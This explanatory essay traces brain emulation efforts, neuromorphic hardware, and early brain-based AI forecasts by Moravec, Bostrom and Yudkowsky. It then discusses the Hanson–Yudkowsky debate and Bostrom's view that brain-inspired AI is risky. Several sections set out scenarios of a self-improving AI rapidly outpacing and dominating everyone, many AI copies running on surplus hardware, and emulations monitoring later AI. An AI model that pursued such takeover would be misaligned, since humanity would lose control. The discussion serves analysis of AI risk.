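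In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of the brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, said Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. It responded by calling for agreed standards of success. Neuroscientists quoted in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* accused Eon of misleading people, since it had combined existing models of the brain and the body. They also asked how the brain could control the legs without the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

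The critics are right by the roadmap's definition. Uploading a fly would mean reproducing a particular fly's memories and habits, or at least the internal causes of its behaviour. Connecting a simplified brain model to a body is useful engineering, but a realistic-looking walk can come from the body model rather than the brain model.

Researchers now have a better map for the next attempt. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes 166,700 neurons in a brain and nerve cord, with the neck connecting them intact. Although AI did much of the tracing, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human work.

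### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, tried to start with mammals. His Blue Brain Project began in 2005 and aimed to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

Markram's models were at about level 5. On the roadmap's faster trend, even a billion-dollar machine able to simulate a human brain at level 5 would not have arrived until about 2022. His promised date was therefore earlier than an optimistic hardware forecast published the year before.

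In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. The team measured samples of cells and used rules to work out where connections would probably form, rather than scanning the wiring of a particular rat. The result was therefore a typical piece of cortex and could not have contained any animal's memories.

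By then Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with an expected budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticized its management and narrow aims in an open letter and threatened to boycott it. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it turned towards brain atlases, shared databases and computing tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

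The ten-year promise clearly failed, but this is weak evidence about emulation in general, because nobody had the data Markram's plan needed and the larger project dropped his original goal after about two years.

### What a human brain would take

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec called direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is tedious, though he thought new instruments might change that. New instruments have since helped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons at one time as they could in 2008. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

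But at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. The images would take up at least two billion terabytes. The largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail so far is about one cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

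Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. Computing power has turned out to be less of an obstacle. According to the 2025 estimates, one modern graphics chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has 0.288 terabytes. Researchers have even used large clusters of such chips to run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how to connect the neurons as a real brain does.

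The hardest problem is linking a brain's structure to its activity, because researchers have to scan synapses in a dead brain but record neurons in a living one. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and physical limits may prevent anyone from doing so in a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect both kinds of data from the same worms, fish and flies, learn rules for predicting a neuron's activity from its structure, and apply them to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules holding across species. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

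Other groups are trying to predict the brain's activity without copying its parts. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even an accurate model of this kind could be only a simulation in the roadmap's sense, like the language model trained on a diary.

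### Chips that imitate neurons

In a spiking chip, one kind of neuromorphic hardware, each artificial neuron stores a number that works like the voltage in the fly model. Incoming spikes raise or lower this number, and when it passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and the number resets. The chip stores connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, so it uses little energy to move data. A neuron also does almost no computation while it receives no spikes.

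The main reason to build chips modeled on the brain is to save energy. Michigan Public (2024) compares the fruit fly, which can fly, walk, mate and avoid predators with about 100,000 neurons, to the world's AI systems, which use as much power as a small country.

Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024 as the largest neuromorphic system yet. It has 1,152 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, which is slightly over 1 per cent of the neurons in a human brain but less than a thousandth of the synapses, if a brain has 200 trillion. The neuron count is also a poor measure of ability, because a network can have a billion neurons and no useful connections.

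Companies train and run their most capable models on graphics processors and similar accelerators instead. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which accelerators do very well. A spiking chip saves energy when most neurons are silent, but in a standard language model most units produce a number at every step. An accelerator can also fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many users' requests.

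Spiking networks are also hard to train. The usual training method calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Researchers can get around this by treating the threshold as smooth during training, but they then have to make this approach work as well as the usual method, which thousands of engineers have spent years improving.

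Accelerators also have an advantage in memory. The graphics chip with 288 gigabytes can hold 288 billion weights at one byte each, more than twice the number of synapses in all of Hala Point. Even researchers who simulate brains have largely moved to graphics chips, and a single chip can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

### Are today's neural networks inspired by the brain?

Artificial neural networks have their roots in research on the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron mathematically in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt built on their work and Donald Hebb's in his learning machine, the perceptron. The convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition go back to a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats.

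Modern networks also share several features with the machine Good imagined in 1965. They contain huge numbers of simple units working in parallel, store what they learn in the strengths of connections, and get the meanings of words from experience. Developers use a form of the positive and negative reinforcement he proposed, but they built these networks without his cell assemblies or radio links.

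Networks and brains also respond in somewhat similar ways. Researchers can use AI models to predict brain activity, although The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether this will help them understand the brain. A good prediction does not show that a model works like a brain. Two very different systems that recognize faces may end up with similar internal signals because both have to distinguish the same faces.

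The first argument against is that artificial networks retain little biology. On the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare models with real brains, a typical artificial network gets the lowest rating for cell types, because it has only one, and for timing, because its units have no equivalent of the moment when a neuron fires. Its wiring does not come from any animal. Google engineers designed the transformer, which today's language models use, in 2017 to translate text better. It lets every word in a passage draw information directly from every other word, which is easy to run in parallel on accelerators, and the engineers did not base it on a brain circuit. Neuroscientists also doubt that brains learn by the standard training method, which sends precise error signals backwards through the network.

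So neural networks are "brain-inspired" mainly in their origins. The important idea they borrowed, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting its connections, was already available to Good and did not require a connectome, an emulation or a spiking chip. Later gains came mostly from more computing power, more data and designs that engineers tested by trial and error. More recently, AI has also helped brain research by tracing neurons through the microscope images that researchers use to map the brain.

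## Why did early AI risk writers stop arguing from the brain?

Some writers who later warned about AI began with brain-based forecasts like those of Moravec and Kurzweil. Eliezer Yudkowsky made one in 1996 and Nick Bostrom made one in 1998. Yudkowsky abandoned the method within a few years and then attacked it. Bostrom kept it longer but became less confident in its conclusions.

### Two forecasts from the 1990s

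Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. In its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he asked what would happen to the steady doubling of computer speeds once AIs were doing the research. He answered that each doubling would take two years of the AIs' own time. Since each doubling would make the AIs think twice as fast, the doublings would come sooner and sooner.

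Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996) attached a date to the argument in *Nanotechnology*, an email to someone who had praised that technology in *Fortune*. He estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and that computers of the time performed 10<sup>12</sup>. Closing that gap would take about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at one every eighteen months, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. The next doublings would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, which add up to three years. He therefore expected the singularity in about 2025.

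He did not take the infinity quite literally. In the same email he called these arguments "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of doubling bacteria never outweighs the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. The date also depended heavily on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Using Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> would have moved the singularity up to late 2009.

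Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a more careful case for machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He multiplied neurons, synapses per neuron, signals per second and bits per signal:

10<sup>11</sup> × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. For the lower figure he used Moravec's estimate from the retina. He then extended the trend from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which managed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>:

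| What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 1,000 neurons, very efficiently | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004 | 2008 |
| Each neuron separately | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015 | 2024 |

AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines. The hardware arrived on schedule. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005. The Frontier supercomputer reached ten times the higher figure in 2022.

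Bostrom proposed creating the software by finding out how the brain learns and giving a machine the same rules. He thought there might be only two or three such rules, because the cortex seems to be a general-purpose learner. When experimenters routed visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns by 2012.

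Early AI risk writers did not stop arguing from the brain. Bostrom was right that a simple learning rule can produce many different abilities, but wrong about which rule. He set aside backpropagation, the usual training method, because it is biologically unrealistic and, he thought, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

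Bostrom kept using brain estimates in a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which gave the same range in different units, 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. But in March 2008 he added a postscript to the 1998 paper, explaining that he had presented only the case for superintelligence by 2033. All things considered, he put the probability below 50 per cent.

### From a prediction to a deadline

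In 1996 Yudkowsky thought an early singularity would be good news. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, his announcement of the essay, he said the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he argued that superintelligences would be ethical, because a mind that questioned all its goals would eventually ask which were worth having for their own sake. If human lives had objective value, he thought, such a mind would find out. He warned against building in rules of conduct because they might backfire.

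Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) was still in a hurry, but now because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI arrived in time to prevent it. He wanted to finish such an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This was his guess at the deadline for beating the weapons, and he said explicitly that it was not the most likely date.

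The brain had little part in this plan. Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. His model was Eurisko, Lenat's program that searched for useful rules of thumb. He rejected the idea that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected a mind to need so much original design that he first proposed recruiting an industry of open-source programmers. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he decided that a small private team might be enough.

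On his later personal website, Yudkowsky described his kind of singularity as having "little to do with Moore's Law" and called everything he had written in or before 2002 "completely obsolete". Those writings included both the forecast and the plan. By then, he had also come to regard AI itself as the danger.

### Does the danger depend on the date?

The argument on that website is that a mind able to rewrite itself would tend to keep the goals it started with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The first mind smart enough to improve itself might therefore decide the future according to whatever goals its makers had given it. The argument doesn't refer to a year, a brain or a number of operations, so if it is sound, it applies whether the machine is built in 2030 or 2130.

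The date still matters to anyone deciding what to do about the danger. If dangerous AI is a century away, it makes sense to spend decades developing mathematical theory and training students, but if it is five years away, only work on existing systems is likely to help. Yudkowsky's own 1999 plan depended on comparing when AI and nanotechnology would arrive. He no longer had to begin with a forecast because the danger does not depend on the date, but that does not make forecasts useless.

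### Is there a fixed amount of computing power that intelligence needs?

Moravec and Bostrom treated the brain's computing power as the amount that hardware had to reach. But a better program needs less hardware. *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), a blog post, points out that dates based on hardware could therefore be too late as well as too early, since the right advances in software might allow superhuman intelligence on the computers of the day. Good had already allowed for the number of components needed to vary ten-thousandfold, depending on how well people designed the machine.

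Yudkowsky (2008), in *Failure by Analogy*, made the point through an imaginary conversation. Someone counts the signals between neurons in a human brain and proposes buying a supercomputer that does as many operations, believing that intelligence is bound to emerge. Yudkowsky asks this person to explain, without mentioning brains, why exactly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second are needed, and the person has no answer. Yudkowsky had used the same number for the same purpose twelve years earlier.

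Moravec and Bostrom both said that a fast enough computer would also need software to be intelligent. They claimed only that the brain shows one amount of computing that is enough, if the programs are as good as evolution's. That is useful evidence even for someone with no theory of intelligence.

The better criticism of brain-based timelines is that the computing power needed to run a human-level program falls as software improves. Suppose that computers are a million times too weak to run such a program and that their power doubles every two years. Closing the gap would take 40 years. If programmers also halve the computing power required every two years, it would take only 20. A forecaster can start from the brain but still has to estimate how quickly software reduces the requirement, which Moravec and Bostrom had not measured.

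Large trained networks have made both sides look partly right. Their abilities have grown with the computing power used to train them, much as Moravec expected. But two networks trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in ability, depending on their design and data, so human-level AI doesn't correspond to any single number of operations per second.

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, two of whom worked at Yudkowsky's institute, tried to draw predictions from the uncertainty about software. They asked whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, like a theory in physics, or is a collection of special tricks. If it follows from simple principles, a conceptual breakthrough could produce human-level AI with little warning, the AI might improve itself suddenly, and people might understand it well enough to show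 that it was safe. They also expected that neuroscientists who worked out why the brain is intelligent could build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, progress should be gradual, and the systems should be opaque and too complicated for anyone to prove safe.

Early AI risk writers thought the evidence weakly favoured the view that intelligence rests on simple principles. A program of fewer than 100 lines could, given unlimited data and computing power, eventually learn to predict as well as any other computable predictor. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species, which suggests that adding more of the same structures helps. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Much of this evidence comes from brains, so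 these writers were still arguing from biology, but to estimate how hard the software would be.

The two possibilities that Salamon and colleagues described turned out to be compatible. Developers train today's networks with a short, general method that people understand well, but how the billions of numbers in a trained network work together is still poorly understood. Developers can therefore build an AI from a few general ideas without gaining the understanding that Salamon and colleagues hoped would come with such ideas.

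### Can people build a mind they do not understand?

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a world where people add numbers by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators look up answers in enormous tables that experts typed in by hand, and fail on any sum that nobody entered. Some experts want to wait for a calculator as powerful as the brain, which one of them expects in 2031, "on April 27 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning". Others want to scan a whole brain, or to train a neural network without ever understanding how it adds. Yudkowsky argued that they were all avoiding the work of finding out what addition is, and that anyone who knew could write a short program for an ordinary machine.

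Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy* argues that a neural network isn't intelligent just because it resembles the brain. An alchemist who coats lead with yellow lemon glaze does not get gold, because a metal's colour isn't what makes it gold. Neural network enthusiasts noticed that their programs were parallel and distributed, like brains. Yudkowsky replied that the programs resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Perhaps brains are intelligent because of the long selection that shaped them, and neurons are merely the material that evolution had available. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they used calculations about air and lift to predict that their aeroplane would fly.

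He returned to the theme in December 2008. According to the summary in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion thread, real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. A reader objected that machine learning routinely produces programs that outperform the alternatives even though nobody understands them.

This reader turned out to be right about ability. Language models do arithmetic, write programs and translate, though nobody wrote down the rules they use. The expert in the parable who wanted to train a network without understanding it had a workable plan. Engineers did need to understand a great deal about how to train networks, but they learned much of it by trial and error.

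The success of these networks does not show that they worked because they resembled a brain. Even the transformer does not copy a brain circuit. Trafton's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* reported an MIT analysis of more than 11,000 networks trained on a navigation task. The networks produced activity like that of "grid cells", the brain cells that help animals keep track of where they are, only when researchers built in particular constraints that real brains do not have. Yudkowsky's criticism of the analogy therefore holds up better than his advice about how to make progress. Readers still disagree about whether he was predicting that neural networks would fail or only arguing that "it works like the brain" was a bad reason to expect success.

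His advice also holds up better as a point about safety. One commenter on *Artificial Addition* compared building AI to William Tell shooting an apple off his son's head, where a near miss could be worse than no shot. A developer can measure whether an opaque network answers questions correctly, but it is much harder to find out what the network would do in an untested situation. This concern later shaped the argument against brain-inspired AI.

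In 2008, a commenter on *Failure by Analogy* pointed out that whole brain emulation is a special case because it does not require a theory of intelligence. The commenter expected the necessary scanning and computing within 15 to 20 years. Another participant accepted that emulation would work eventually, but doubted that anyone had yet reproduced a useful biological function just by studying individual neurons. The 2024 simulation of the fruit fly's brain comes close to a counterexample. The first commenter's 15 years have passed, and scanning is still nowhere near good enough to emulate a human brain.

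### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky also objected to assuming that an artificial mind would be like a human one. All people share almost the same brain design, and they have met no other minds that can talk, so they tend to treat features of human psychology as features of intelligence in general. An engineer could build minds unlike any that evolution has produced.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to consider every mind that could be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such minds, and a single exception would make a claim about all of them false, such as "any intelligent machine would value human life". This undermines his own 1996 argument that superintelligences would discover ethics. It also limits what we can infer from the brain about a machine's motives, even if the brain is a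 good guide to the computing power required.

But we can't infer which minds engineers are likely to build from the number of possible minds. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal are aeroplanes, and factories still produce aeroplanes. Someone who copied a human brain would start from a human mind, and a developer who trains a network on billions of pages of human writing selects for one that uses human concepts. As a result, language models are more familiar in conversation than we would expect of a mind picked at random from Yudkowsky's space of possible minds.

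That familiarity is weak evidence about what such a network would do with more power. An actor can reproduce a character's speech without sharing the character's aims, and training on text rewards accurate reproduction. The wide range of possible minds is therefore a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human-like motives, but showing that inhuman motives are likely requires an argument about how a particular training method shapes motives.

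### Can anyone see the date coming?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect a clear signal that human-level AI is close. He began with a psychology experiment in which a waiting room fills with smoke. Students who are alone report the smoke about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent of the time when they are sitting with two actors who ignore it. Yudkowsky suggested that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He thought no event would make worrying about advanced AI socially acceptable in the same way before it arrived.

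He argued that even the people doing the work often cannot tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who supervised the first self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium in 1942, had been 90 per cent confident in 1939 that it was impossible.

Yudkowsky chose two cases in which success came earlier than an expert expected. Many technologies have come later than expected, including AI itself, as Charles Platt had complained to Vinge. Yudkowsky's examples show that experts can badly misjudge how long a technology will take, but not that they usually overestimate it.

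Uncertainty about the date also doesn't remove the need for a forecast. Someone who says that nobody can know the year still has to decide how much effort to put in now, and any sensible decision implies some probability. If the chance of human-level AI were just 1 per cent each year, the chance over thirty years would be about 26 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be about 45 per cent. Yudkowsky's examples are a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, and it is also reasonable to criticise Kurzweil's 2029 for being too narrow.

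Developers can now often predict from smaller trials how much a larger network's average error will fall. It is harder to predict which practical abilities will come with that improvement, or how those abilities will affect the world. In 2021, Yudkowsky attacked a new generation of forecasts based on biology.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate

In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and Hanson had the fullest early argument about what would follow human-level AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities. Hanson expected growth to come from many competing people and firms, most likely through brain emulations, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI might rewrite itself and become far more capable than everyone else.

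Hanson opened by imagining a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what evidence would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

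Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

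Yudkowsky replied that the evolution of human brains was the better comparison. He pointed to "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Engelbart's computers helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own program would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

Hanson also listed conditions that make one competitor more likely to dominate: early wins make later wins easier, quality depends on a few crucial choices, and rivals cannot copy one another. Humans had displaced other apes partly because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations. Farming and industry spread more evenly because information leaked between groups. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, so the dispute was largely about which conditions would apply to AI.

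Hanson then turned to emulation, describing a world in which people could copy brains but had no other machine intelligence. He expected engineers to find easy shortcuts early on, making the copies several orders of magnitude more efficient than a cautious first version. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could do this without understanding how the copied mind worked. He argued that anyone who could make the copies a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also know enough to make them smarter. Unless they were made smarter, he thought, the copies would merely be people made of silicon, and their arrival would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense or Good's.

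Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, argued that the brain emulations Hanson expected could quickly lead to the superhuman AI Yudkowsky expected. Suppose an emulated researcher could do a hundred years of study in eight hours and then be copied a million times. Shulman doubted that such a group would need more than a month to write a superhuman AI. He also expected governments to seize any company about to release millions of emulations, because they would upset the military balance and drive wages below what people need to live. Hanson answered that emulation was like other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs, and that talk of extinction made sense only if one assumed a war.

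Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and argued that if most such bursts are slow enough for investors and rivals to join in, somebody has to show why AI would be an exception. They debated again in person in June 2011 without settling the question.

So far, AI has developed in a way that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described. Yudkowsky was right that capable AI would come before emulations of human brains. But it came from large companies spending heavily on data and computing power, and several of them have comparable systems, which is closer to Hanson's view that many groups would contribute and ideas would leak between them. The two mainly disagreed about what happens once AI can do most of the research that improves AI, so developments so far are only indirect evidence about who was right.

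### What if the hardware is ready first?

Shulman and Anders Sandberg took the argument further in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Critics of hardware-based forecasts had answered that software was the real obstacle. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that a delay in software could make the eventual transition more abrupt, because hardware would keep improving while programmers struggled.

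If a human-level program arrives when the largest computer can just run it at human speed, its owner gets one artificial worker at enormous cost. If the program arrives twenty years later and computing power doubles every two years, a machine of the same price can run about a thousand copies, or perhaps fewer copies that think faster. Later writers called this surplus computing power a hardware overhang. On this argument, hardware parity still matters because an AI that arrives around that time would be slow and expensive, while one that arrives much later could be copied many times immediately.

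The argument works best if a final insight suddenly produces a program that turns idle computers into minds. In practice, AI software improved in stages, and companies bought more computers as each stage became useful, so there was no twenty-year store of spare capacity for a working program to use. Developers also needed much of the available hardware just to create the best networks.

But training also leaves surplus computing power. As a rough rule, a network needs six operations per connection to learn from one word fragment and two to produce one. A company that spends three months training a network on ten trillion fragments could therefore use the same machines to produce thirty trillion in the next three months. That is almost four million per second, enough for nearly 400,000 copies each writing ten fragments a second. The true number would be lower, because the chips are usually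 less efficient at generating text than at training. Shulman and Sandberg's basic point still holds, though, that the machines used to create a capable AI can immediately run many copies of it.

### The brain as evidence about growth

Yudkowsky returned to his dispute with Hanson in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treated an intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether that gain is enough to make the next improvement possible. He looked for evidence in the returns to larger brains, faster thinking and bigger populations.

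In *New report*, the post that announced the work, Yudkowsky gave the example of human ancestors, who evolved steadily larger brains. He thought this trend was better read as evidence that extra brain tissue had become more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved, than as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain adds. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection favours growth only while the benefits outweigh such drawbacks. Better wiring would increase the benefit of each additional neuron. Applied to AI, this suggests that better programs make extra hardware more worthwhile and that the returns from adding hardware need not shrink quickly.

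But brains could also have grown because richer or more easily digested food provided enough energy for a larger brain, even if its wiring stayed the same. Culture also complicates the argument, because people inherit language and techniques that no individual could have invented, and a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn. As Salamon and colleagues noted, simple cultural inventions such as the scientific method have greatly increased what communities of people can work out. If culture accounts for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, a single AI could not make a similar gain just by improving its own design, unless it could also use or replace the work of a whole society.

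## Why was brain-inspired AI seen as a dangerous route?

Yudkowsky complained that neural network enthusiasts expected intelligence to follow from a mere resemblance to the brain. Other writers in the same circle worried about nearly the opposite, that engineers might well learn enough from the brain to build a powerful AI but not enough to make it safe. The best-known version of this argument is in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

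The worry is about copying the brain's design, which is no reason to stop using the brain's computing power to estimate when AI will arrive. Anyone who fears brain-inspired AI must also think it feasible. The worry could therefore explain why people in the AI risk communities hesitated to promote brain research, but not why they lost interest in Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates.

### Bostrom's argument

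Bostrom was applying a principle he had named in 2002, differential technological development. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) defines it as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Even if all these technologies will arrive eventually, the order in which they arrive may matter. Bostrom compared three kinds of machine intelligence: whole brain emulation, neuromorphic AI, and "synthetic" AI, which engineers design without imitating the brain.

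Bostrom first asked whether emulation would be safer than synthetic AI. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a summary written for an online reading group, lists three possible advantages of emulation, along with Bostrom's doubts about each. One is that people already know a lot about how human minds behave. However, they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and a careful team could design a synthetic AI to be easy to understand. Another is that emulations might inherit human values. But a copy good enough to do paid work might not preserve the original person's values, and humans are often not very nice.

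The third possible advantage was a slower "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones. Emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than a well-designed AI, so they would have less spare hardware to use. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it would also make it more likely that several rival groups ended up with such machines, which Bostrom thought bad. Grace doubted that an emulation takeoff would be slower. She thought progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt, because a brain model that lacks one essential ingredient may do nothing useful until someone supplies it.

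Bostrom pointed out that even if emulation is safer, research aimed at it might produce neuromorphic AI first, since that may require only a few ideas from the brain rather than a complete copy of one. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, he noted that researchers already knew some of the brain's principles: it is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it processes perception in a hierarchy of stages. If only a few more principles were missing, emulation researchers might discover them long before they could copy a whole brain, and someone else could then use them.

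Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was the worse outcome because its makers could succeed without fully understanding it. He compared this to an exam, where a student who works out the answers usually understands more than one who copies a classmate's. He objected to brute-force searches for intelligent programs for the same reason. He preferred a mathematical route, because programmers might be able to prove theorems about how the system would behave as it became more intelligent. A neuromorphic AI would also lack emulation's main attraction, since it would not be a copy of any person and might have no human motives.

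Even if the emulation project succeeded, Bostrom thought somebody would probably go on to build synthetic AI, because he expected it to be more powerful in the end. The world would then face a "second transition" with its own dangers. He saw reasons to think this transition would be easier than a direct jump from humans to AI. Many fast emulations would already exist, so the new AI would be less of a leap. Emulations might be closer to the AI in ability, and so better able to control it. The group that led in emulation might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without hurrying. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

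Whether to promote emulation also depends on timing. If emulation is going to arrive before AI anyway, hastening it only leaves less time to prepare. If AI is going to arrive much earlier, speeding up emulation modestly will not change the order. Promoting emulation therefore makes most sense for someone who expects the two to arrive at about the same time. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has another reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying.

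The exam comparison is the part of the argument that has aged worst. It depends on the assumption that the alternative to copying the brain is careful design by people who understand what they are building. But the AI that companies built is also opaque, so opacity is now a weaker argument against neuromorphic AI.

### The 2011 workshop

People at the Singularity Institute had been discussing the question for several years. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll from a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. She suggested that what psychologists already knew could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions that gave emulations good incentives. She also suggested that fast, numerous emulations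 could monitor later, less humanlike AI. In a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she presented emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI rather than a stable end point.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit were more cautious. Their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. They expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation, and their most important tiebreaker was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they thought made a good outcome less likely. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the workshop's report, which readers discussed on LessWrong in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*.

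The two results are compatible. Respondents to the 2009 poll judged whether emulation would be safer if people had it, while the 2011 group considered whether people should push for it. Someone could think emulations would be the safest kind of machine intelligence and still expect a push for them to produce a different kind. Neither result is strong evidence about the risk, because both come from self-selected people at the institute's own events. According to the 2011 report, its method of collecting opinions also had "many shortcomings".

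One reader of the report questioned why neuromorphic AI should come first, since simulating neurons accurately does not show anyone how to arrange them into a mind, any more than having transistors shows how to write an intelligent program. Another reader answered that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will probably be able to simulate its simpler parts before the whole. Work on the worm and the fruit fly partly supports both readers. Researchers can now simulate some simple circuits well, but this has not yet given them a general design for intelligence.

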